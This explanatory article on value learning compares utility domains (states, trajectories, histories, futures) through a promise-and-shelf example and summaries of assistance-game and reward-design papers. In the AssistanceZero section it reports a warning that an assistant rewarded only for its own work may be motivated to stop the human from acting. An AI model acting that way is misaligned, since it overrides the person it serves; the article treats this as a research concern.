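# What a learned human utility function ranges over: states, trajectories or whole futures

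## The problem and the terms it uses

A utility function assigns a number to each item in a set, called its domain, so that options with a higher expected number are preferred. In value learning, a branch of AI research, a machine has to infer such a function from people's choices and then act on it. Much of the work in the field concerns which behaviour counts as evidence and how to allow for human mistakes. A more basic question is what the domain contains. It could contain states of the world at one moment, sequences of states and actions, the machine's record of its own inputs and outputs, or complete futures. Some human preferences can be expressed in one of these domains but not in another.

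The shelf example, a constructed case with invented numbers, makes the difference concrete. A woman wants a shelf in her daughter's room. In step 1 she either promises her daughter to build it by hand or makes no promise. The machine that helps her registers what she does as her action in step 1, but the state in its model lists only physical things: the wall, the planks, the tools. These are the same either way, so the promise leaves no trace in the state. In step 2 either she or the machine builds the shelf. The result is the same shelf on the same wall, and the end state is identical in all four cases. Her utilities are these:

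| | She builds it by hand | The machine builds it |
|---|---|---|
| She promised | 10 | 0 |
| She did not promise | 6 | 8 |

She would rather leave the work to the machine unless there is a promise, in which case she strongly prefers to do it herself.

The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) restates the classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a person's preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of prospects the gambles share, then some utility function ranks every gamble by its expected value, and that function is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit. The 0 in the table therefore only marks the bottom of the scale. The 8 means that the woman is indifferent between a machine-built shelf with no promise and a gamble with an 80% chance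 of a kept promise and a 20% chance of a broken one.

### Inferring the function from choices

The usual recipe is Bayesian. The machine starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate function. It has a model of how a person with a given function would choose. It then watches, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard model of choice, called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

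$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In step 1 of the shelf example, promising is worth 10, because she can then keep the promise, and not promising is worth 8. Nothing follows step 2, so $Q^*$ there is the utility in the table.

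Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the machine considers only two candidates, each with a probability of 50%. One is the woman's real function. The other assigns 6 to any hand-built shelf and 8 to any machine-built one, whether or not she has made a promise. She has promised, and she builds the shelf by hand. The probability of that choice is about 0.99 under the real function and about 0.27 under the other, so the machine raises its probability for the real function from 50% to about 79%. If she had made no promise and left the job to the machine, the probability of that choice would have been about 0.73 under both candidates, and each would have stayed at 50%.

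The domain has to be chosen before the data is observed, because the update can only move probability among functions that the prior contains. If all of these are functions of the final state, the real utility function is not among them, and observing more shelves will not add it.

Even with the right domain, behaviour does not determine a unique utility function. Bajgar and colleagues note that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, however many demonstrations the machine is given. In the shelf example, doubling all four utilities and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability unchanged.

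Economists met the same difficulty independently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey economists' methods alongside those of machine learning, where inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The largest published application they know of is a model of route preferences in Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips. They also describe an assumption from economics that applies to the shelf example. The analyst sees only part of what the decision maker sees, so a perfectly consistent person can look random. A machine whose state omits the promise would see the woman build by hand on some days and hand the job over on others, all in what its model lists as the same state, and could easily conclude that she hardly cares who builds the shelf.

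### States, rewards, assistance games and world models

A state is a description of the world at one moment, in the variables of a given model. An action is what an agent does in a state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. In the standard framework, the Markov decision process, each step also yields a reward $R(s,a)$, and the agent maximises the expected sum of rewards over time. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later. The reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, action or transition. Earlier events can affect it only through information in the current state.

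An assistance game puts a person and a machine into one such process. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the game with a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both receive. The parameter $\theta$ encodes what the human wants, and only the human observes it. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$ and learns from the human's behaviour. It always aims to maximise the human's reward, so a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning does not come to want coffee itself.

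The form has hardly changed since. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human and the robot take turns, and the reward is still a function of the current state, the two actions and $\theta$. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft. Here $\theta$ is the finished house, one of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a reward of $1$, and doing so incorrectly earns $-1$.

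In such a game, the assistant's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, depends on the whole sequence of states and actions so far, while the reward depends only on the current step. The assistant could remember the woman's promise and treat it as a clue to $\theta$. But no value of $\theta$ would make the reward in step 2 depend on whether she had promised, if the state carries no sign of the promise.

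What the state carries depends on the world model, or ontology: the variables and laws with which an agent describes and predicts the world. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) treats a state as a summary of the agent's history, kept because the future is predictable from it. Promises can easily drop out of such a summary. Planks, screws and tools predict how the building will go, and the promise adds nothing to that prediction. In that paper the agent receives rewards as part of its history, and the summary must keep whatever helps to predict them. A machine that has yet to infer the utility function gets no such signal, and so has less reason to keep the promise. (If its model also predicted the daughter's face when she sees who built the shelf, the promise would earn its place after all.)

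Some variables in a world model are latent, meaning the agent infers them and never observes them directly. Whether the glue behind a bracket has set is latent for anyone who can see only the bracket. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lets utility depend on latent variables by defining it on the machine's observations and actions together with the internal states of its environment model. It weights each possible course of those states by its probability given what the machine has seen. The machine needs a latent variable for "she promised" before it can assign a probability $p$ to the promise. Building by hand then has an expected utility of $6 + 4p$, and leaving it to the machine has $8 - 8p$, so the machine should leave the job to her when $p$ exceeds one sixth.

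### The candidate domains

In symbols, with the episode running from time 0 to time $T$, the candidates are:

| Domain | Utility | What it has to work with in the shelf example |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | $U(s_T)$ | one item, the shelf on the wall |
| States and actions, summed | $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$ | two rewards for step 1 and two for step 2 |
| Trajectory | $U(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_T)$ | four trajectories |
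| Interaction history | $U(h)$, with $h=(a_1,o_1,\dots,a_t,o_t)$ | four histories if the machine overheard the step 1 conversation, otherwise two |
| Whole future | $U(w)$ | every course of the world that contains one of the four cases |

In the second row, each step has a reward, and the utility is the sum of these rewards. In the third row, the utility doesn't have to be a sum, so the function can assign any number to each trajectory. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) uses one intermediate form, in which the reward depends on sequences of states instead of single states, but the rest of the Markov decision process, including the sum, stays the same.

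Unlike the trajectory, the interaction history records the machine's experience. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), it consists of the machine's own actions $a$ and observations $o$, and a utility function maps each finite history to a number between 0 and 1. The history does not include the world behind the observations. The woman's promise can appear in it only as a sound picked up by the machine's microphone, and a promise made out of earshot doesn't affect the history unless its effects reach the sensors later. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also assign a utility to each history, with the discounted sum of rewards as a special case. They found that the limits of this domain need careful definition, because some of the machine's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history. If the lack of further predictions is interpreted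 as a chance that the interaction ends, then histories that end early need utilities too.

A whole future $w$ is a complete course of the world, including what nobody observes and what happens after the episode, such as whether the daughter still trusts her mother's word at twenty and how long the shelf holds. If the utility function ranges over whole futures, each cell of the woman's table covers a great many of them, and her 10, 0, 6 and 8 are expected values over those futures.

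### What a sum of rewards can rank

The discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory can serve as its utility, so a reward function ranks trajectories. But not every utility function on trajectories can be written as such a sum, because the reward function generally has far fewer values. For example, in a task with ten steps and two options at each, where both options always lead to the same next state, a Markov reward on states and actions has 20 values, but there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, trajectories. A utility function on trajectories can set all 1,024 utilities independently, whereas a sum of rewards can only combine the same 20 values.

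The restriction affects the order of the trajectories as well as their exact values. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that in some environments there are orderings of trajectories, and likewise of policies, that no Markov reward produces. In one of their examples, the task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. The state is a pair of coordinates and does not record the last move. No Markov reward ranks the four policies that never turn strictly above all the rest. Similarly, no reward on the states and actions of the machine's model can produce the woman's ranking in the shelf example.

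Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh identified the assumption responsible. They take finite trajectories as the outcomes and find that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone permit every ordering of them, including one in which the better of two endings depends on the route that led there. An extra axiom, memorylessness, rules this out by letting one ignore the past when comparing two continuations from the same state. (The plain sum of rewards needs a stronger axiom.) They consider memorylessness reasonable where the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. But preferences can depend on the past even then. In the shelf example, the current state is enough to predict the building work, yet the woman's preference still depends on what happened before.

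A machine can give up the Markov restriction, but the resulting objective can be hard to optimise. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. These include arbitrary functions from trajectories to real numbers, and the paper describes such formalisms as generally intractable to optimise. It also observes that many methods for learning rewards implicitly assume the Markov form, since their reward models map one transition to one number. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, allows the function to depend on history. It adds that, with this allowance, the choice between the terms "utility" and "reward" makes no material difference.

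### Which domain, and in whose world model

Discussions of this subject often merge the question of which domain the utility function should have with the question of whose world model describes that domain. The two answers can vary independently.

A function on trajectories can fail if the trajectories are described too coarsely. If the machine's model has a single action, "talks to her daughter", that covers step 1 with and without the promise, the four trajectories become two, and no function on them can return the woman's four utilities. A richer description can make rewards on states and actions sufficient. If the state includes a variable for an outstanding promise, the reward in step 2 can depend on the promise, and the sum of rewards can reproduce her table exactly. Even $U(s_T)$ would work if the final state recorded what she had promised and who built the shelf. *Settling the Reward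 Hypothesis* (2022) mentions a similar repair in its discussion of work by Abel and colleagues, where a simple procedure for constructing states resolves one of the counterexamples.

The complaint that a utility function over states cannot express the value of a promise may be about the domain or about the variables. Abel and colleagues' set-up allows for the second possibility, because the designer may define the task with every detail of the environment in view, while the learning agent can model the environment only with a restricted class of functions. The woman's world model includes promises, but the machine's may have no matching variable, and the machine may later replace its variables with better ones.

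Defining the utility function over whole futures also leaves open how those futures should be described. A complete course of the world, written as particle positions, contains the promise as pressure waves in the air of a child's bedroom, but the function would still have to identify those waves as a promise.

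## Utility over states in assistance games and inverse reward design

Most working models of value learning attach rewards to single steps. The early papers on assistance games and reward design did this, and newer work largely still does.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The assistance game got much of its present form in 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with office supplies. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples, and $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the human prefers paperclips. The state has three entries: the paperclips she owns, the staples she owns and the number of the round. Making $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples earns

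$$R = \theta p + (1-\theta)q$$

The human moves first and can make two items in total. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that a staple is worth 0.51 to her and the other item 0.49. Making two staples would earn her 1.02, while making one of each would earn 1. But if she makes two staples, a robot that takes her choice at face value will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, even though it earns 0.02 less on her own move. In the optimal equilibrium she does this whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

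Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the game reduces to a single-agent planning problem, and that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. Once the robot has updated that belief, it can act optimally without remembering past events, including any promises.

The experiments used an even simpler domain. A robot moved around a grid, and its reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features of the state, so the reward did not depend on actions. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, the robot estimated the weights better when a simulated human chose her demonstration to teach than when she simply collected the reward.

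### AssistanceZero

Assistance games stayed small for years, typically with ten or fewer possible values of $\theta$. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than $10^{400}$ possible houses and is the main evidence that the approach scales. A state is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of cells, each holding one of ten block types (including air), plus the players' positions and inventories. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which makes over 20,000 possible actions. Only the human can see the goal house.

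The reward uses an edit distance $d(s,\theta)$, the smallest number of block placements and removals that would turn the state $s$ into the goal $\theta$. If $s'$ is the next state, then

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

(The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its text gives $+1$ for a correct block, which requires this order.) If we add these rewards up without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel:

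$$\sum_t R_t = d(s_{\text{start}},\theta) - d(s_{\text{end}},\theta)$$

The total reward depends only on the building's distance from the goal at the start and at the end. Although the reward is formally a function of a state and two actions, it is in effect a utility function on the final state, and discounting adds a preference for early progress.

The reward is therefore the same whoever does the building. It splits into a part for the human's action and a part for the assistant's, and a correct block adds 1 to either. An assistance game could in general give 2 points for a block the human places herself, but here $\theta$ is a grid of blocks and cannot represent that preference. The evaluation goes further and favors building by the assistant, because it treats fewer human actions as better. By this measure, a machine-built shelf would count as a success even after a promise.

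Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it mostly failed. Early in training, a randomly placed block is usually wrong and reduces the reward, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. They then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

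In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the goal (which block belongs in each cell) and the human's next action, and a separate tree search uses those predictions to plan. The first test paired each assistant with a simulated human trained to imitate recorded players. The second used a simulated human that also plans ahead, and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One, called "pretrained", predicts the human's own next action, much as code autocomplete does. The other is the same network after further training on recordings of an expert human assistant.

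| Test | Assistant | Goal completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| First | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| First | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Second | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Second | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Second | Further trained on expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Second | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

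Sixteen people then built houses alone and with each of three assistants. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on expert recordings and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. These are good results for a goal that a final state can describe, but they offer little evidence on whether people want to place some blocks themselves, because each participant built a house drawn at random from a test set rather than one they wanted.

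### Two formulations from July 2026

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defines the reward over states and the actions of both the human and the robot, and works through a small block-building example. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human has one of two figures in mind. One figure needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the robot places one. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong block subtracts 1, whoever places it.

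By assumption, the human doesn't care where the figure stands or which way it faces, as long as it is upright. The model therefore treats states that differ only by a shift or a rotation on the ground as one state. There is a technical reason for this: a Boltzmann model of choice gives distorted probabilities when many actions are equivalent. But it also settles a question of value before any learning begins. A child who wants the tower by the window has a preference that no $\theta$ in this model can express. (It has a side effect on learning too. The human's very first block tells the robot nothing, since every place she could put it counts as the same action.)

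Most of the paper is about inference. Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if she were working alone, and assigns probability $b$ to her wanting the figure with two side blocks. When she places a block at the side, that probability rises to at most $2b/(1+b)$, however rational the robot assumes she is. If $b = 0.2$, it reaches at most one third, so the robot finishes the other figure whatever she does. A robot that expects her to choose blocks partly as signals becomes certain of the right figure after one move, in the limit where she is fully rational.

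The other formulation has no physical state. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds. In each round the human observes her current $\theta$ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive $r(a_H, a_A; \theta)$, a number between 0 and 1. The paper gives efficient algorithms that get at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks as the rounds go on. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

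This sparse reward can represent the woman's whole utility table from the shelf example if one round is one evening. She promises or doesn't, and the assistant builds the shelf or leaves it to her. Each of the four pairs of actions gets an independent reward, and dividing her utilities by 10 puts them in the right range. If we split the evening into two rounds, one for the promise and one for the building, the table no longer fits, because the reward in the second round can't depend on what she did in the first. The reward can give two actions a joint value if they fall within one round, so the designer's choice of round length affects which values it can express.

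The model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allows $\theta$ to change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. Their guarantees therefore don't cover the two-round version if the promise in round one produces a different $\theta$ in round two. They also prove that there are fundamental limits to learning when an adversary may choose each $\theta$ in response to earlier rounds. A promise is a much weaker influence than an adversary, so that result doesn't show that promises are unlearnable.

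### Inverse reward design

In assistance games, a robot learns from what people do. Designers also write reward functions, but they leave things out of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

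The running example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a designer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She is thinking only of grass and dirt paths, and her training map contains only these and the target. When the robot later encounters lava, her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value because she never considered it. A robot that maximises the function literally may therefore drive straight in.

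The inference begins with a list of features $\phi$, such as the number of steps on each type of terrain. A reward function is a vector of weights on these features, so a trajectory $\xi$ has the reward $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Alice writes down proxy weights $\tilde w$. The true weights are $w^*$, and the training environment is $\tilde M$. The robot assumes that she is more likely to write a given proxy if optimising it in the training environment produces behaviour that is good by the true weights:

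$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories that the proxy leads to, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Write $\tilde\phi$ for the average features of those trajectories. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each candidate $w$:

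$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The normalising term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the proxies that Alice might have written. The training map has no lava, so every proxy leads to zero steps on it, and the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$. The robot therefore learns how Alice trades grass against distance, but its probabilities for the lava weight remain the same as in the prior, so it is still as uncertain about lava as it was before.

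This uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximises expected reward acts on the average weight and ignores the spread. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case among weights sampled from the posterior. On test maps with 5% lava, it avoided lava more reliably than a robot that took the proxy literally. This held even in a harder version with no explicit lava feature, only 50 raw sensor readings whose distribution differs between terrains. All methods did much worse when the features came from a classifier whose only categories were grass, dirt and target. A robot that plans for the worst case would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

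The designer chooses the features in advance, so the posterior covers only reward functions built from them. The paper acknowledges that the method could not be expected to work if the features encoded terrain as red, green and blue colour values, because probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this restriction on rewards in principle. It assumes only that the space of true rewards has a prior and that approximate Bayesian inference is feasible, though someone must still supply that space.

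A missing feature is worse than an unknown weight. Lava has a feature, or at least affects the sensor readings, so the robot is very uncertain about its value and can act cautiously. If the features for the shelf example are "the shelf is level", "she built it" and "the machine built it", then every weight vector in the posterior gives a machine-built shelf the same value whether or not she had promised. The promise therefore doesn't lower the worst-case value over the posterior, and the machine will break it with no sign of doubt.

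More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method treats them all as observations of one true reward. A designer could write a reward that favours leaving it to her on an evening with a promise, and another that favours building it on an evening without one. No single reward over the three features above favours both choices, so the method could at best produce a compromise.

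### The practical case for states

A reward on states or single steps leaves little to learn. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) learns a delivery robot's reward from people's choices between routes. The features are the length of the path and which of four kinds of terrain it crosses, so a person's preferences are described by a handful of weights, and a modest number of questions can be enough to estimate them. An unrestricted function on trajectories would need a separate value for every route.

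Such a reward also carries over to new situations. Once the robot has a weight for grass, the weight applies on any map with grass, even if the robot has seen none of that map's trajectories before. Tung and colleagues vary the environment while they ask their questions, for example by replacing grass with gravel, because a reward learned in one fixed setting may fail to generalise. They report more accurate rewards than earlier methods, both in simulation and with users. But as the lava case shows, the reward transfers only when the new situation is a new arrangement of familiar features.

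Planning gets cheaper too. If rewards attach to single steps, the best continuation from a state is the same however the agent arrived there, so a planner can compute it once and reuse it for every path that passes through. The worst-case planner in *Inverse Reward Design* shows what happens otherwise. One version took the worst weights for each trajectory as a whole, and its objective no longer split into a sum over states, which put it outside the standard planning framework. The other took the worst weights separately at each step, which keeps the sum. In a preliminary comparison, the stepwise version was substantially more robust. (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues suspect that this was an effect of working with a limited sample of weights.)

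States can also be evidence in their own right. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that a robot usually enters a place where people have already been acting. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that they took care to walk around it. Their algorithm looks at a single state $s_0$ and asks how probable it would be under each candidate reward, adding up over all the past trajectories that could have led there:

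$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The method worked well in simulated rooms. The robot walked around the vase without being told to. It inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more. In another room, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was still running, so the robot concluded that someone wanted the train to run and put in the other battery. A robot using a rival method that penalised every change immediately broke a moving toy train to keep it in place.

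The algorithm failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route the human would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that the human had taken care to avoid it, and the robot walked through it. Shah and colleagues also had to assume that the robot knows how the world works and has hand-written features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced these with learned models that simulate backwards in time from the observed state. In simulated robots, this method recovered fairly good behaviour from a few states and sometimes copied a skill from just one. According to the paper, information from observed states cannot completely replace other supervision of the reward.

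In the shelf example, a finished shelf on the wall is evidence that somebody wanted a shelf there. But the end state is the same in all four cases, so it is equally probable under every hypothesis about promises and can't help distinguish between them. The reward that Shah and colleagues infer also depends on states alone.

### What the sum leaves out

Rewards on single steps cannot reproduce the woman's utilities over two pairs of evenings. In the first pair, she promises and builds the shelf by hand on one evening, and on the other she makes no promise and the machine builds it. In the second pair, she promises and the machine builds on one evening, and on the other she makes no promise and builds by hand. Both pairs contain one step with a promise, one without, one shelf built by hand and one built by machine, and the machine's model represents each step as occurring in the same state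 in both pairs. Any reward on those states and actions must therefore give both pairs the same total, whatever its values and whatever the discount factor within an evening. Her utilities add up to 18 for the first pair and 6 for the second.

A gamble with an even chance of either evening in the first pair is worth 9 to her, and the same gamble on the second pair is worth 3. The machine has to assign the same value to both gambles.

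How much utility she loses this way depends on how often she makes promises. Suppose she makes one on a share $p$ of evenings, and the machine sets its reward for step 2 to her average utility. That average is $6 + 4p$ for a hand-built shelf and $8 - 8p$ for a machine-built one. The same expressions apply to a machine unsure about one particular promise, but here $p$ is a long-run frequency that the machine can't update on the evening itself. If she promises on one evening in ten, the machine builds every shelf and breaks every promise, and each broken promise lowers her utility by 10. If she promises on one evening in three, it leaves every shelf to her, including the ones she would gladly have handed over.

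## Utility over trajectories, and when it reduces to rewards on states

A utility function on trajectories can reproduce the woman's table, but rewards on single steps can't if the state doesn't record the promise. Using different reward values or a more flexible discount factor doesn't fix this, but adding one bit of memory to record the promise does.

### A proof on the shelf example

Call the state in step 1 $s_0$ and the state in step 2 $s_1$. The machine's model has the same $s_1$ whether or not she has promised. Suppose that some Markov reward $R$ with a discount factor $\gamma$ reproduced her utilities. An evening with the action $a_0$ in step 1 and $a_1$ in step 2 would then have the utility

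$$U(a_0,a_1) = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1)$$

If we compare the two ways of building the shelf, the reward for step 1 cancels:

$$U(a_0,\text{hand}) - U(a_0,\text{machine}) = \gamma\,[R(s_1,\text{hand}) - R(s_1,\text{machine})]$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $a_0$, so building by hand must change utility by the same amount with or without a promise. In her table, it raises utility by 10 with a promise and lowers it by 2 without one.

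She prefers the hand-built shelf after a promise and the machine-built one otherwise, so the same difference in reward would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. No Markov reward can therefore even rank her evenings correctly, whatever the sizes of her utilities. Letting the reward depend on the next state as well doesn't help, since the next state is also the same in both cases.

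Some versions of reinforcement learning let the discount factor vary with the step just taken. The comparison of two pairs of evenings, which ruled out a fixed discount, no longer works here, because the reward for building can count for more after a promise than after none. Write $D$ for $R(s_1,\text{hand}) - R(s_1,\text{machine})$. The machine now needs

$$\gamma(\text{promise})\,D = 10 \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma(\text{no promise})\,D = -2$$

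A discount factor is never negative, so $D$ would still have to be both positive and negative. The best available compromise sets $\gamma(\text{no promise})$ to 0, which gives utilities of 10 and 0 after a promise and 7 and 7 without one. The machine would then keep every promise and be indifferent about the other evenings. But a factor of 0 gives no weight to anything later, so in a longer episode the machine would also be indifferent to everything else that followed an evening without a promise.

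A variable discount does help with some preferences. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. The paper assigns reasonable-looking utilities to seven routes and shows that no reward on the three states reproduces them with a fixed discount. A discount that depends on the state and action can reproduce them, and it may exceed 1 on some steps as long as later rewards fade in the long run. But such a discount can only stretch or shrink the difference between two continuations, so it can't represent the effect of the promise, which reverses that difference.

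### One bit of memory

Suppose the state also includes a bit $b$, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 if she makes the promise. The difference in reward between building by hand and by machine in step 2 can then depend on whether she promised. Step 1 earns nothing, and each reward in step 2 is her utility for that trajectory divided by $\gamma$ to undo the discount. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a hand-built shelf earns 11.1 if $b=1$ and 6.7 if $b=0$, and a machine-built one earns 0 if $b=1$ and 8.9 if $b=0$. The discounted sum then equals her utility in all four cases.

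The usual planning shortcut also works again, because the best continuation from each of the two states no longer depends on how the evening began.

### The axiom behind a Markov reward

The reward hypothesis, associated with the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* lists conditions under which this is true. The paper starts from preferences over gambles on finite histories, where a history is any sequence of steps. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms then guarantee a utility function $u$ on histories.

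That is already enough for a reward of a trivial kind. If a step $t$ follows the history $h$, let its reward be the change in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h\cdot t$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. The intermediate utilities cancel in the sum, leaving the utility of the whole history. If an unfinished evening has a utility of 0, building by hand earns 10 after a promise and 6 after none, as it should. But the reward is a function of the whole history. The paper points out that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it, because this generally requires a complete memory of the past.

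For a reward that depends only on the latest step, a fifth condition is necessary, called temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $A$ and $B$ be any two histories, or gambles on histories, and put a step $t$ in front of one of them. For every $A$, $B$ and $t$, the person must be indifferent between two gambles:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

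The case $\gamma(t)=1$ is the easiest to picture. A fair coin decides whether she gets $A$ or $B$, and one of the two comes with the step $t$ in front. She must not care which one. For other values of $\gamma(t)$, it is clearer to rewrite the condition in utilities:

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Putting $t$ in front of two continuations may shrink the difference between them, but always by the same factor, whatever the continuations are.

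The main theorem states that the five axioms hold if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 with

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

To derive this formula from the axiom, we set the utility of the empty history to 0 and define $r(t)$ as the utility of the step $t$ alone. If $B$ is the empty history and $A$ is $h$, the equation for utilities becomes $u(t\cdot h) - r(t) = \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, which is the formula. Because $\gamma$ can vary, the theorem covers discounted rewards, average rewards and tasks that end.

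In the shelf example, let $A$ be "she builds by hand" and $B$ be "the machine builds", each as a one-step history. No promise comes before them, so their natural utilities are 6 and 8. Let $t$ be the promise. With $\gamma(t)=1$, the gamble on the left is worth $(10+8)/2 = 9$ to her and the one on the right is worth $(0+6)/2 = 3$, but the axiom requires her to be indifferent between them. She would be indifferent only if $\gamma(t)$ were −5. We could choose other utilities for the one-step histories, but if $A$'s were higher than $B$'s, the factor for the step "no promise" would be negative instead.

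*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also connects the axiom to memorylessness, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's condition that an earlier step never changes the ranking of two continuations. The paper proves that this is equivalent to temporal $\gamma$-indifference once $\gamma(t)$ may take any non-negative value. (The proof takes $\gamma(t)$ to be positive. A factor of 0 makes all continuations equally good, which memorylessness forbids unless they were equally good before.)

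When the axioms hold, the paper's efficient algorithm can build the reward and the discount from a few comparisons, using a person's preferences over single steps and over the same step taken twice. Using it for the woman would be risky because it assumes that the axioms hold. It would never compare a promise followed by a hand-built shelf with a promise followed by a machine-built one, and it would return a reward with no sign that anything was missing.

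### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

We can use the axioms to locate the failure, but not to work out how common it is. Abel and colleagues studied this question using three definitions of a task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal, with every other policy worse. The second is a partial ordering of policies, with great ones, good ones and ones to avoid. The third is a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.

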